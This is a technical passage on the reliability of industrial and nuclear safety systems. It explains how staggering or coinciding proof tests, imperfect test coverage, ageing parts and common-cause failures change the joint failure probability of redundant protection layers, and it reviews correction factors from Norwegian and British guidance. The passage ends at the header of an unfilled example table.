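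The first of Contini and colleagues' two conditions is that built-in diagnostics detect less than 90% of dangerous failures, since the test dates matter only for the rest. But their figures show the reduction declining gradually. For two components, it was still 35% when diagnostics detected 90% of failures and 27% when they detected 99%. At 99%, the joint unavailability was about 3 in 100 million, so there was little left to reduce.

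Their second condition, that the proof test reveals every hidden failure, is harder to meet. For two components, the reduction fell from 38% with a complete test to 16% when the test covered 90% of failures, and to under 5% when it covered 70%. Failures that the tests miss soon make up most of the total. Contini and colleagues conclude that staggering has no practical advantage if the test is incomplete. That seems too strong for the 90% case, where the peak still fell by 31%. They varied test coverage only in a model without shared failures.

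### Studies of reactor safety systems

Nuclear engineers studied test schedules early because reactors depend on standby equipment that operators must test often. Argonne National Laboratory's *Unavailability Modeling and Analysis of Redundant Safety Systems* (1979), by Jussi Vaurio and Dominic Sciaudone, compared three schedules for an auxiliary feedwater system, which sends water to a reactor's steam generators if the main supply fails. The system had two electric pumps and one steam-driven pump, and any one of them was enough.

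The crew tested each pump every 30 days, which took it out of service for 2.26 hours each time. The model also included repair time, failures caused by testing and failures that the test missed, but no common-cause failures. Under random testing, the offsets between the pumps' test times had no pattern. Under nearly simultaneous testing, the crew tested the pumps one after another.

Vaurio and Sciaudone calculated three cases. In the first, all three pumps had power. In the second, there was no steam, so only the two electric pumps were left. In the third, the outside electricity supply had failed as well, so each electric pump depended on a diesel generator. The table gives the average unavailability per million. For the yearly average, they estimated that the plant would be in the first case 70% of the time, the second 27% and the third 3%.

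| Case | Random | Staggered | Nearly simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pumps | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Two electric pumps | 47 | 37 | 51 |
| Two pumps on diesel power | 543 | 483 | 720 |
| Yearly average | 29 | 25 | 36 |

Staggered testing was best in every case, and its yearly average joint failure probability was 31% lower than with nearly simultaneous testing. The sawtooth curve accounts for only part of this reduction. With two electric pumps, random failures contributed 13.5 per million under staggered testing and 13.7 under nearly simultaneous testing. Nearly all the difference came from the tests themselves, which contributed 23 per million when staggered and 36 when nearly simultaneous. If the crew tests the second pump right after the first, the second is out of service while the first may still be under repair.

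The sawtooth effect was visible when the pumps ran on diesel power. A generator's failure probability rose to about 3% by the end of the month. Random failures contributed 331 per million with staggered tests and 462 per million with nearly simultaneous ones. The electric pumps and their valves failed much less often during standby. Most of their failure probability came from faults that testing or starting the equipment could cause. That part was constant throughout the month, so the test dates did not affect it.

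Which of the other two schedules was worse depended on how often the crew tested. With three pumps, nearly simultaneous testing was the worst only when the test interval was longer than 600 hours (25 days). For two pumps, Vaurio and Sciaudone explain that when test intervals are short, random test dates often fall close together, so both pumps may be out of service at the same time.

American plants stagger the tests of their emergency diesel generators. Degonish (2026) explains in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* that one generator must remain available while the crew tests the other. If one proves inoperable, the plant's operating rules require follow-up on the other within 24 hours. For equipment outside these rules, each plant chooses its own schedule and may stagger the tests without follow-up.

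Failure records usually don't show which schedule a plant was using, which affects the estimates analysts draw from them. The American data that Degonish used included about 145 independent failures to start and one event in which two generators failed from a shared cause. His estimate of the probability that both of a plant's generators would fail to start from a shared cause ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 in 100,000, depending on which schedule he assumed for the data and for the model. That range is wider than the factor of two that staggering is supposed to provide.

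Krcal and Bäckström (2014), writing for nuclear analysts in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, describe staggered testing as the most common practice, although risk models often assume sequential tests. The 61508 Association, whose guidance is for industrial safety systems more generally, says it would be "very unusual" for a plant to test the sensors of a safety function in rotation. An analyst therefore can't assume that a method suited to one industry describes testing in the other.

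Full staggering, which gives each component its own test date, becomes impractical when there are many components. *Multi-Group Staggered Tests for Highly Redundant Systems* considers the protection system that shuts down a boiling-water reactor. One widely studied version has so many parallel components that independent failures rarely disable it, so common-cause failures dominate its unreliability. Staggering would reveal these shared failures sooner, and to make it practical the paper proposes dividing the components into groups and testing each group together. Its example is the control-rod notch test, in which operators move every withdrawn rod by at least one notch. The paper concludes that the scheme reduces the risk from common causes.

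Bäckström and colleagues describe the same compromise on a smaller scale. If a plant has four parallel sets of equipment and tests two at the start of the interval and the other two halfway through, a shared failure of all four is about half as likely to be present as when all four are tested together. The benefit depends on the number of separate test dates, so a plant with a hundred components could get most of the benefit by testing them in a few groups.

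### Shutdowns, bypasses and mistakes

Many tests have to wait for a shutdown. Closing a pipeline's emergency valve stops the flow, so an operator would rather test it when production has already stopped. If the plant has one shutdown a year, the operator tests both valves in the same week. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 120* deals with a similar problem at reactors that have limited means of testing their protection systems during operation. The standard operating rules at the time treated testing every protection system every six months as desirable, and the commission weighed the risk at these plants against the cost of modifying them.

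A test during operation usually takes a layer out of service. Suppose the crew tests valve A during the January shutdown, when no demand can occur, and valve B in July with the pipeline running. During the July test, the pipeline depends on valve A alone, which has a 1% chance of being stuck. Staggering reduces the joint failure probability from independent failures by 0.5 in 10,000, so the July test cancels this benefit if valve B is out of service for more than 44 hours. Including the reduction in shared failures from the earlier example raises the limit to about eleven days. Few valve tests take that long, so the stronger objection to staggering is probably the lost production.

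Systems with several channels can keep working during a test. Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023) describes two ways to test a channel in a four-channel system. The crew can set the channel under test to signal a shutdown, so that a signal from any one of the other three stops the reactor. A single fault can then cause an unnecessary shutdown. The crew can instead bypass the channel, so that two of the other three must signal a shutdown to stop the reactor. According to Curtiss-Wright, which sells equipment for bypass testing, the regulator allows bypassing for a limited time because it adds very little risk.

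Tests can also leave equipment broken. Vaurio and Sciaudone searched American reports of feedwater failures from 1974 to 1976 and found six in which a test had disabled a component and nobody had repaired it. They estimated from the plants' operating time that about 3,000 tests had been done, or 2 such failures per 1,000 tests. Random failures of an electric pump and its valves gave an average failure probability of about 0.6 in 1,000 over the monthly interval. The count is small and the data are old, but they suggest that careless testing can add more to the average failure probability than random failures during a month of standby.

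Such mistakes are another reason for separate visits. Suppose a technician leaves a valve disabled in 2 tests out of 1,000 and, when testing two valves on the same day, repeats the mistake on the second valve one time in ten. The probability that both valves are disabled all year would then be 2 in 10,000, which is more than the 1.33 in 10,000 from independent failures. If the mistakes were independent, the probability of both valves being disabled this way would be 4 in a million. The one-in-ten chance is invented, but even a much smaller one would matter.

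Separate test dates prevent only mistakes tied to a particular day, such as using a faulty gauge or working in a hurry. At Buncefield, the contractor's staff misunderstood the purpose of the padlock, and they would probably have made the same mistake on a second switch six months later. Preventing such an error takes a different technician or a better procedure.

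## Layers with different test intervals, imperfect tests or ageing parts

The factors of 4/3 and 5/6 assume equal test intervals, perfect tests and constant failure rates. Few real pairs of valves meet all of these conditions. The sections below relax these assumptions one at a time, while still assuming no common-cause failures.

### One valve tested more often

Suppose the crew tests valve A every January and July, but valve B only in January. Valve A's average failure probability falls to 0.005 and valve B's stays at 0.01, so the product of the averages is 0.5 in 10,000. From January to June, both probabilities climb from 0 to 0.01, and the joint probability averages 0.33 in 10,000. From July to December, valve A starts again from zero while valve B climbs from 0.01 to 0.02, and the joint probability averages 0.83 in 10,000. The average for the year is 0.58 in 10,000. The correction factor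 for the product of the averages is therefore 7/6, or 1.17, instead of 4/3.

The same reasoning works for any whole number k of valve A tests per valve B test. Valve B's ramp can be split into a staircase with k steps, one for each of valve A's intervals, and a short ramp on top of each step. Each step is constant during valve A's interval, and multiplying by a constant causes no error. Only the short ramps rise along with valve A's ramp. They are 1/k as high as the full ramp, so the excess over the product falls from 1/3 to 1/(3k), and the factor is 1 + 1/(3k). The 61508 Association reaches the same formula by adding up the intervals one by one. The factor is 1.08 if the crew tests valve A every three months and 1.03 if it tests monthly.

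Valve A's extra test reduces the joint unavailability by 56%, from 1.33 to 0.58 in 10,000. An analyst who multiplies averages would expect a 50% reduction. Moving valve B's test to April, halfway between two of valve A's tests, lowers the factor further to 11/12 and the joint unavailability to 0.46 in 10,000. The choice of dates changes the factor half as much as it does when both valves have the same interval.

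### Intervals that rarely line up

Suppose the crew tests valve A every two years and valve B every three, starting on the same day. The pattern repeats every six years. In that time the crew tests valve A three times, and valve B's last test was zero, two and one years earlier. Whatever stage valve A has reached, valve B is early, midway and late in its interval equally often, so their failure probabilities are nearly uncorrelated over time.

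A small correlation remains because valve B's possible stages are a whole year apart. In general, let g be the longest period that fits a whole number of times into both intervals. The joint unavailability then exceeds the product of the averages by λ₁λ₂g²/12. Here g is one year, so the excess is 0.33 in 10,000, exactly as with two yearly tests. But the averages have grown to 0.02 and 0.03 and their product to 6 in 10,000, which makes the factor only 1.06. For intervals in the ratio p:q, in lowest terms, the factor is

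1 + 1/(3pq).

Franel published the underlying integral in 1924, according to *Franel Integrals of Order Four* (McIntosh, 1996). It gives the average product of two sawtooth curves that run from −1/2 to 1/2 and complete a and b cycles in a unit of time. This average is the square of the greatest common divisor of a and b, divided by 12ab, according to *Proofs of McIntosh's Conjecture on Franel Integrals and Two Generalizations* (Berndt, Xie and Zaharescu, 2022). If a and b have no common divisor greater than 1, the average is 1/(12ab). Dividing it by 1/4, the product of the mean heights when the curves run from 0 to 1, gives the excess of 1/(3pq).

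Berndt and colleagues also note that the average product of any odd number of these curves is zero, by symmetry. The factor for three layers is therefore easy to calculate if their tests all coincide on some date, because only the three pairs contribute. For intervals of one, two and three years, the pairs add 1/6, 1/9 and 1/18 to 1, giving a factor of 1.33, compared with 2 for three equal intervals. If two layers share the same interval and the third has a much longer one, the factor approaches 4/3, which agrees with the ratios of average to peak on MathPages. Four layers need an extra term for the product of all four deviations, and McIntosh found no comparably simple formula for it.

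The error can be negligible when the test intervals have no common divisor greater than 1. MathPages describes a system with inspections every 67, 20 and 1 flights. For two layers with intervals of 67 and 20 flights, the factor is 1 + 1/4,020.

This is a long-run average, however. With intervals of 12 and 13 months, the factor is 1.002, but the pattern of test dates takes 13 years to repeat. In the first year or two after a shared test date, the tests nearly coincide and the ratio is close to 4/3. Six years later, they are about half a year apart and the ratio is near 5/6. An engineer assessing the plant for the next two years should use the actual dates rather than this average.

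### Failures that the test misses

Test coverage, the fraction of hidden failures that a proof test reveals, varies widely between components. *Safety* (Merten, 2025), an introductory article for automation engineers, gives typical ranges of 85–95% for pressure transmitters and 50–95% for valves. Timing a valve's movement, for example, does not show whether the valve seals when closed.

The failures that a test misses stay in the valve until someone overhauls it in a workshop or replaces it. *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* (Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck, 2016) gives a typical time of 15 to 20 years before this happens, compared with one to three years between proof tests, or up to five in petrochemical plants. In the worst case, the failures stay for the plant's whole life of 30 to 40 years.

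Each valve therefore has two sawtooth curves, one on top of the other. The failures that the test can find build up for one test interval τ, and the rest build up for the much longer overhaul interval T. With coverage c, the average failure probability is

cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2.

Suppose the two example valves are both tested every January with 80% coverage and overhauled every ten years. For each valve, the first sawtooth rises to 0.016 each year and averages 0.008, while the second rises to 0.04 over the decade and averages 0.02. The average failure probability is therefore 0.028, almost three times the 0.01 of a perfectly tested valve, although the test misses only one failure in five.

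If the crew also overhauls both valves in the same shutdown, the slow curves rise together for ten years. The joint unavailability is then 9.5 in 10,000, which is 1.21 times the product of the averages, 7.84 in 10,000. Of the 1.65 in 10,000 difference, the yearly curves contribute 0.21 and the ten-year curves 1.33. The other 0.11 arises because each valve's yearly curve rises slightly in step with the other's ten-year curve. The factor of 1.21 is lower than the factor of 1.33 for perfect tests, but the absolute error is five times as large.

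| Test coverage | Average failure probability of each valve | Product of averages | Joint unavailability | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 1.3 in 10,000 | 1.33 |
| 95% | 0.0145 | 2.1 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.019 | 3.6 in 10,000 | 4.3 in 10,000 | 1.18 |
| 80% | 0.028 | 7.8 in 10,000 | 9.5 in 10,000 | 1.21 |
| 50% | 0.055 | 30 in 10,000 | 39 in 10,000 | 1.28 |

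The factor is lowest at around 90% coverage, where the two curves are about equally high. Their periods differ so much that their ups and downs partly cancel, which makes each valve's failure probability steadier relative to its average. At lower coverage the ten-year curve dominates and the factor climbs back towards 4/3, as it also does if the crew waits longer to overhaul the valves. At 80% coverage and twenty years between overhauls, the factor is 1.25 and the joint unavailability is 29 in 10,000.

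Coverage matters far more than the correction factor here. An analyst who assumes perfect tests and multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 gets 1 in 10,000, which is too low by a factor of 9.5. Allowing for coverage raises the estimate to 7.8 in 10,000, and the shared test dates add the remaining 21%. Coverage is hard to know. Gabriel and colleagues found that manufacturers seldom supplied figures, especially for valves and other final elements.

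Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg*, a paper from a supplier of safety systems, includes the coverage in its formula but still gives too low a figure for two parallel channels. The formula adds the probability that both channels have a failure the test can find to the probability that both have one it can't. It leaves out the mixed case, in which one channel has a failure the test can find and the other has one it can't. Without common-cause failures, the formula gives 6.2 in 10,000 for the example, which is about a third below the correct figure and also below the product of the averages.

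### Choosing the overhaul dates

The 61508 Association considers it "highly likely" that a plant will schedule its overhauls to coincide with routine tests, because one shutdown can serve for both. It adds that the coincidence has less effect when the two periods differ widely. The link between one valve's yearly tests and the other's overhaul is an example, contributing only 0.11 in 10,000 above. But two valves that share an overhaul date have ten-year curves with the same period, so the caveat does not apply to them.

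Moving valve B's yearly test to July while leaving both overhauls in the same shutdown lowers the factor only from 1.21 to about 1.16. Contini and colleagues likewise found that staggering has little benefit when tests are incomplete. If the crew instead keeps both yearly tests in January and overhauls valve B five years after valve A, the factor falls to 0.96. The joint unavailability drops by 21%, to 7.5 in 10,000, without any extra tests or shutdowns if the plant already shuts down every January.

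Overhauling the valves at different times also limits failures with a shared cause. With a β of 5%, shared failures that the yearly test misses add 10 in 10,000 if the crew overhauls both valves together. If the overhauls are five years apart, either one restores the protection, so the figure halves to 5 in 10,000. As with proof tests, this benefit is larger than the one from the sawtooth effect.

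### A failure probability that no test removes

Some failures are present from the start and don't build up. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* describes a Norwegian method, used mainly in the oil and gas industry, that adds a fixed probability for failures that proof tests do not reveal. Their example is a fire detector in the wrong place, which may pass every test, however frequent, and still not respond to a fire.

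A fixed part raises the average failure probability without adding any variation over time. If each layer has a fixed part q on top of its sawtooth average m = λτ/2, the excess over the product of the averages remains m²/3, while the product grows from m² to (m + q)². The factor is therefore

1 + (1/3) · [m/(m + q)]².

If the fixed part equals λτ/2 in both layers, the factor is 1 + 1/12, or 1.08. For the example valves, the product would be 4 in 10,000 and the joint unavailability would be 4.33 in 10,000. If only one layer has a fixed part of this size, the factor is 1.17. For the electric pumps in Vaurio and Sciaudone's feedwater study, the fixed part was larger than λτ/2.

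Analysts can model failures that tests miss either as a fixed probability or through test coverage, and Lundteigen and Rausand see no general rule for choosing. They suggest asking whether regular testing has any effect on the failure in question. For two layers, the choice changes the correction factor. Two valves, each with an average failure probability of 0.028, have a factor of 1.21 if the missed failures accumulate over ten years, as in the earlier example. If the analyst instead gives missed failures a fixed probability of 0.018 and assumes that yearly tests find all other failures, the average is the same but the factor is only 1.04.

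A low factor doesn't make the estimate safe, because the fixed parts may have a common cause. If one designer chose the positions of the fire detectors in both layers, a single misunderstanding could leave both sets in the wrong place. Suppose each layer has a 1% chance of such a mistake, and a tenth of the mistakes affect both layers. The probability of losing both layers this way is 10 in 10,000, more than twice the 4.33 in 10,000 calculated for independent failures.

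### Parts that wear out

All the factors so far assume a constant failure rate. *Analytical formulas of PFD and PFH calculation for systems with nonconstant failure rates* (Rogova, Lodewijks and Lundteigen, 2017) notes that most published formulas do too, although the failure rate of parts that wear may not be constant. The paper instead uses the Weibull distribution, in which the failure probability, while small, grows roughly as time t to the power α. An α of 1 means a constant failure rate. With an α of 2, the rate rises in proportion to the part's age, so the failure probability rises faster as the next test approaches.

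For two layers with the same α and coincident tests, the average of t^(2α) over the interval is τ^(2α)/(2α + 1). The average of t^α is τ^α/(α + 1), and the product of two such averages is τ^(2α)/(α + 1)². The factor is therefore

(α + 1)²/(2α + 1).

This gives a factor of 4/3 for α = 1, 1.8 for α = 2 and 2.3 for α = 3. If only one of the two layers ages, with α = 2, the factor is 1.5. If three layers all age with α = 2, it is 3.9, compared with 2 at a constant failure rate.

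The factor rises because ageing concentrates the risk at the end of the interval. A valve with an α of 2 and an average failure probability of 0.01 reaches 0.03 just before its test, compared with 0.02 at a constant failure rate. Two such valves have a joint unavailability of 1.8 in 10,000, and 76% of their joint downtime falls in the last three months of the year, compared with 58% at a constant rate.

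The formula holds only if the crew renews the worn parts at every test. Usually the crew only checks that the valve closes, which doesn't remove corrosion. The probability of failure then rises in a nearly straight line each year, but more steeply than the year before, until the crew replaces the valve. *Reliability modeling subsea SIS partial testing subject to delayed restoration* models subsea equipment similarly, with degradation that continues over successive partial tests.

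For two valves of the same age with an α of 2, many yearly tests and a shared replacement date, the error has two sources. Testing both valves at the same time contributes a factor of 4/3 within each year. Their failure rates also rise together in a straight line over their whole life, which contributes another 4/3. The combined factor is 16/9, or 1.78. Replacing one valve halfway through the other's life reduces the combined factor to 10/9. An analyst who updates the failure rates every year, instead of using a lifetime average, needs only the first 4/3.

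How strongly real valves age is uncertain, and Goff's survey of riser valves does not provide a value for α.

The table lists the factors for two layers with independent failures. The tests coincide wherever the intervals allow it, unless a row states otherwise.

| Assumption | Factor | Direction of the error in the product of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Equal intervals, perfect tests, constant failure rate | 1.33 | Too low |
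| One layer tested twice as often | 1.17 | Too low |
| One layer tested twice as often, the other's test halfway between | 0.92 | Too high |
| Intervals of two and three years | 1.06 | Slightly too low |
| Intervals of 67 and 20 flights | 1.0002 | Practically none |
| 80% coverage, shared overhaul every ten intervals | 1.21 | Too low, with five times the absolute error of perfect tests |
| 80% coverage, overhauls five intervals apart | 0.96 | Slightly too high |
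| Fixed part equal to λτ/2 in both layers | 1.08 | Slightly too low |
| Ageing with α = 2, parts renewed at every test | 1.80 | Much too low |
| Ageing with α = 2, parts renewed only at a shared replacement date | 1.78 | Much too low |

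## Correction factors in standards and handbooks

Engineers can look up many of these factors instead of deriving them. In Norway, the research institute SINTEF includes a correction factor for multiple layers in its PDS calculation method, whose name abbreviates the Norwegian for "reliability of computer-based safety systems". The Norwegian oil industry's guideline 070 contains a simplified version. In Britain, the 61508 Association published coefficients for coincident and staggered tests in 2024.

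### How much authority the documents have

Norwegian operators encounter the PDS factor through two recommendations. In guidelines to its regulations, the regulator Havtil (2010) advised operators to use IEC 61508 and guideline 070 for safety systems. Guideline 070 in turn recommends the PDS method, according to the method's handbook, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009). SINTEF develops the method with the PDS Forum, a group of oil companies, equipment vendors, consultants and researchers. Hauge and colleagues describe the method as mainly for engineers who are not reliability experts, with formulas as simple as accuracy allows.

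Operators, vendors and consultants wrote the first version of Guideline 070, an industry guidance document, in 2000. The industry association, now called Offshore Norge, has revised it several times since. It lists revision 6, *Recommended guidelines for the application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, as the current version, with only minor adjustments since the previous one.

Most of the international documents that give calculation methods are also advisory. IEC 61508 is a standard, but its reliability formulas are in an informative annex (Part 6, Annex B), so an analyst may use another method. ISO/TR 12489 and the American ISA-TR84.00.02 are technical reports. The current edition of IEC 61511-2 (IEC, 2016) is guidance on applying the process industry's standard.

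The 61508 Association describes its 2024 documents as current best practice but does not prescribe particular measures, because these depend on the installation. It calls its notes on calculating the staggered coefficients "nothing more than an aide memoire".

### A factor for layers with spare parts

The ratio 2ⁿ/(n + 1) applies to layers that a single component failure can disable. Many layers have redundant components, such as two parallel valves of which one must work, or three sensors of which two must work. The order of a layer, O, is the number of component failures needed to disable it. If M of its N components must work, the order is N − M + 1, so both examples have order 2.

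The failure probability of a single component rises in a straight line after a test. For a layer of order O tested all at once, several such lines multiply, so the probability grows as the time t to the power O:

Pₖ(t) = Aₖ · t^(Oₖ).

The constant Aₖ contains the failure rates and the number of combinations that disable layer k. For two parallel valves it is λ², and for the three sensors it is 3λ², because any of three pairs is enough. The average over the test interval is

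Aₖ · τ^(Oₖ)/(Oₖ + 1).

When all the layers' tests coincide, the joint failure probability is the product of these curves. The powers of t add up, so its average is

(A₁ · A₂ · … · Aₙ) · τ^(ΣOₖ)/(1 + ΣOₖ).

Dividing this by the product of the layers' averages cancels every Aₖ and τ. The correction factor (CF) that remains is

CF = (O₁ + 1)(O₂ + 1)…(Oₙ + 1)/(1 + O₁ + O₂ + … + Oₙ).

Lundteigen's lecture slides *On industrial practices and use of the PDS method* (2007, last revised 2016) present this formula. For n layers of order 1, it reduces to 2ⁿ/(n + 1). The table shows the factors for two layers.

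| | Second layer: order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer: order 1 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| First layer: order 2 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| First layer: order 3 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

The factor rises with the order because a layer with redundant parts is very unlikely to fail soon after a test and much more likely to fail near the end of the interval. Ageing has the same effect on a single valve. Two layers of order 2 have the same factor, 1.8, as two ageing valves with α = 2.

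The factor corrects only for timing between layers. The average for each layer must already be correct, which for two parallel valves means using (λτ)²/3 instead of (λτ/2)². With four valves arranged as two layers of two, squaring λτ/2 makes the estimate too low by a factor of 4/3 for each layer, and multiplying the two layer averages makes it too low by a further factor of 1.8. The combined error is 4/3 × 4/3 × 1.8 = 3.2, the same factor as for four single valves tested on the same day.

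### Choosing the order of a mixed layer

Real safety systems rarely have a single order. Lundteigen gives an example with two systems, either of which can prevent the accident. The first has a group of three components of which two must work, a single component and a parallel pair. The second has three parallel components, a parallel pair and a single component. Each system needs all of its groups, so it fails if its single component fails, whereas disabling one of its other groups takes two or three component failures. Common-cause failures can also disable a whole redundant group at once. The formula needs one number for each system, and she describes three of the PDS method's six ways to find it.

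The maximal-order method uses the highest order in each system, which is 2 for the first and 3 for the second, so the factor is 3 × 4/(1 + 2 + 3) = 2.

The minimal-order method uses the lowest order, which is 1 for both because each contains a single component. The factor is 2 × 2/(1 + 1 + 1) = 4/3.

The structural-average method weights each group by its share of the system's failure probability. In the first system, independent failures in the group of three contribute 6%, those in the parallel pair contribute 3%, and single and common-cause failures contribute the other 91%. The weighted average is a fictitious group in which 1.06 of 1.15 components must work, which has order 1.15 − 1.06 + 1 = 1.09. The corresponding group for the second system needs 1 of 1.04 components. Lundteigen gives this system an order of 0.96 and obtains a factor of

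(1 + 1.09)(1 + 0.96)/(1 + 1.09 + 0.96) = 1.34.

Her slide has 1.96 instead of 0.96 in the denominator, which would give a factor of 1.01. The order of 0.96 also seems to be a mistake, since a system can't fail with less than one failure. The rule N − M + 1 gives an order of 1.04 − 1 + 1 = 1.04, which makes the factor 1.36.

Anyone who knows the shares can calculate the factor exactly, so the approximation isn't necessary. The calculation pairs each part of one system with each part of the other, multiplies their shares by the factor for their two orders, and adds up the results. For Lundteigen's example this gives 1.35. The structural average is therefore accurate, while using the minimal order gives a result 2% too low and using the maximal order gives a result 48% too high.

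Lundteigen considers the maximal order unrealistic unless the single components are very reliable, and the minimal order perhaps more realistic. She finds the structural average unintuitive. She marked this part of her slides for revision to match the 2013 edition of the handbook, so the variants may have changed since.

### Why common causes favour a low order

A common-cause failure disables a redundant layer in a single event, however many backup components the layer has. The probability of such a failure rises linearly after a test, like the failure probability of a single valve, so the failure counts as order 1. A redundant layer therefore behaves like a layer of order 1 if most of its failures have a common cause.

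Suppose each of two layers has two parallel valves like the example valve, with coincident tests and no common-cause failures between the layers. The table gives the exact factor for different values of β within each layer.

| β within each layer | Share of the layer's failure probability from common causes | Factor between the layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.80 |
| 1% | 43% | 1.56 |
| 5% | 81% | 1.40 |
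| 10% | 90% | 1.37 |

When β is 5%, the minimal-order factor of 1.33 is 5% too low and the maximal-order factor of 1.80 is 28% too high. The minimal-order factor is more accurate whenever β is above about 1%.

This effect grows with the number of redundant components. The PDS method distinguishes failures that disable two components from those that disable three or more, and multiplies β by a factor that depends on the arrangement. The factor is 0.5 for three parallel components and 2 for a group in which two of three must work. Lundteigen derives both values by assuming that a cause that has disabled two components will also disable the third half the time.

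If β is 5%, three parallel valves like the example valve have a failure probability of 2.5 in 10,000 from common causes and 0.02 in 10,000 from independent failures. The maximal-order method would assign this layer order 3 because of the independent failures, which account for less than 1% of its failure probability.

### The three numbers in guideline 070

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (guideline 070, revision 4, 2020) covers multiple layers in an appendix on calculating failure probabilities. The association warns that multiplying the systems' average failure probabilities gives a "non-conservative" result unless the systems are entirely independent, which it says is rarely the case. It lists simultaneous proof tests, close location and shared utilities such as hydraulics or electricity as sources of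 dependence.

For a quick correction, the guideline has a table with a factor of 1 for one system, 1.33 for two and 2 for three. The table assumes equal test intervals and does not account for the internal structure of each system. Its factors are the minimal-order values for systems that contain at least one single component, or whose failures come mostly from common causes. The common-cause case fits the guideline's advice that analysts can often neglect independent failures in redundant groups and calculate only the common-cause part, except for field equipment with relatively high failure rates.

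The association adds that the factor may in rare cases give slightly non-conservative figures, and that this is normally not a problem. For two layers of parallel valves, the guideline's 1.33 is 26% below the correct factor when β is zero, but 2% below when β is 10%. If the plant staggers its tests, the factor is too high. For two single valves tested six months apart, the correct factor is 0.83, so using 1.33 overstates the joint unavailability by 60%.

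The PDS method adds a fixed probability for failures that tests miss. Lundteigen gives 0.0005 as the usual value for a component, which would lower the factor for the example valves only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.30.

The factor covers only one of the dependencies the association lists, the shared test dates. Two layers with the same hydraulic supply also need a common-cause term. Lundteigen describes a rough rule from the PDS method for non-identical components. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the two failure rates and the arithmetic mean of the test intervals, and judges β case by case. β should be no higher than the lower of the two components' own values.

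Suppose one valve has a λτ of 0.02, another has a λτ of 0.005 and β is 2%. The geometric mean of 0.02 and 0.005 is 0.01, so common causes add 0.02 × 0.01/2, or 1 in 10,000. Independent failures add 0.25 in 10,000 if the averages are simply multiplied, and 0.33 in 10,000 after the correction for coincident tests. The common-cause term is twelve times as large as the correction. Using the geometric mean becomes unreliable when the failure rates differ a lot. With a β of 10% and rates that differ by a factor of 100, the calculated common-cause rate equals the better valve's total failure rate.

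Guideline 070 sets minimum SIL requirements for individual safety functions. The association stresses that meeting them does not ensure that the whole facility meets its risk criteria; that requires a quantitative risk assessment of the facility. The effect of testing several layers on the same dates belongs in that assessment, because the figure for a single function does not include it.

### The British coefficients

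The 61508 Association's documents came out of a working group on assessing safety integrity levels. The group wanted a spreadsheet calculator but could not find a source that collected all the formulas and derived them from first principles. The association added limited test coverage and staggered testing to the calculator. It says that limited test coverage had become a topic of interest, especially to regulators, and that staggered testing brought considerable "on paper" benefits for highly redundant systems.

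The calculator adds up every way enough components can fail together. Each component may have a failure that diagnostics detect, a hidden failure that the proof test will find, or a failure that remains until replacement. For a combination of K hidden failures, the calculator multiplies the product of their average probabilities by a test correction factor. This factor is 2ᴷ/(K + 1) for coincident tests and comes from a table for staggered tests.

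The published table covers up to ten components and includes groups that fail when only some of their components are down. The selection below compares its values with the coincident factors.

| Components in the group | Failures in the combination | Factor, coincident tests | Factor, staggered tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.83 |
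| 10 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 10 | 93 | 0.10 |

The staggered factors are averages over all possible combinations of components. When four components are tested in rotation at three-month intervals, the factor is 0.96 for a pair tested three months apart and 0.83 for a pair tested six months apart. Four of the six pairs are tested three months apart, so the average is 0.92. This average is correct for a group that any two failures would disable. For one particular pair, the correct factor is the one for that pair's test dates.

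The "on paper" benefit is largest in the last row, where staggering reduces the factor for ten components almost 900-fold. But for ten valves like the example valve, the joint unavailability from independent failures is already below 1 in 10¹⁸ with coincident tests, and almost any common-cause failure would be far more likely. The association considers staggered testing of a function's inputs very unusual, so the coincident column is the relevant one for most plants.

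A further coefficient applies when the crew tests components together and replaces them together. It corrects for cases where one component has a failure that the test will find and the other has a failure that only replacement will remove. For two components replaced every Z test intervals, the coefficient is 1 + 1/(3Z), the same as for two valves with unequal test intervals. With yearly tests and replacement every ten years, it is only 1.03.

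Many of these terms are negligible for ordinary systems. The association includes them because unusual cases occur and an exact calculation takes no extra effort in a spreadsheet. However, the association intends the calculator for one subsystem at a time. An engineer who applies it separately to two protection layers and multiplies the results corrects for test timing within each layer but not between them.

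### Mean downtimes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 derives its results differently, using components' mean down time. The 61508 Association criticises this method as complex, often confusing and unexplained in the standard, with terms that cancel out.

For two parallel components tested together, a calculation with mean downtimes multiplies the rate of joint failures, 2λ · (λτ/2), by their mean duration, τ/3. The result is λ²τ²/3, as before. The assumption about test timing enters through the mean duration, which is τ/3 only if the tests coincide.

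Like the calculator, this approach gives the average for one redundant group. When dependencies between layers need detailed modelling, the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association refers analysts to the time-dependent fault trees and Petri nets described in IEC 61508-6 Annex B and ISO/TR 12489.

### Combining the layers before averaging

These methods have one rule in common, which is to average last. An analyst can apply it without a correction factor:

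1. List the failure rate, test dates, test coverage and replacement date of every component.
2. Calculate the failure probability of each layer at one moment, including common-cause failures within the layer.
3. Multiply the layers' probabilities at that moment and add the probability of any shared cause that disables all of them.
4. Repeat this for moments spread evenly over the whole repeating pattern of tests.
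5. Average the results.

An example plant has two protection layers. The first is two parallel valves with a β of 5%, and the second is a single valve. The crew tests the first layer on 1 January and the second on 1 April. All three valves have a λτ of 0.02, and no common-cause failures affect both layers. The table gives the probabilities in the middle of each quarter.

| Date | Parallel pair down | Single valve down | Both layers down |
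|---|---|---|---|
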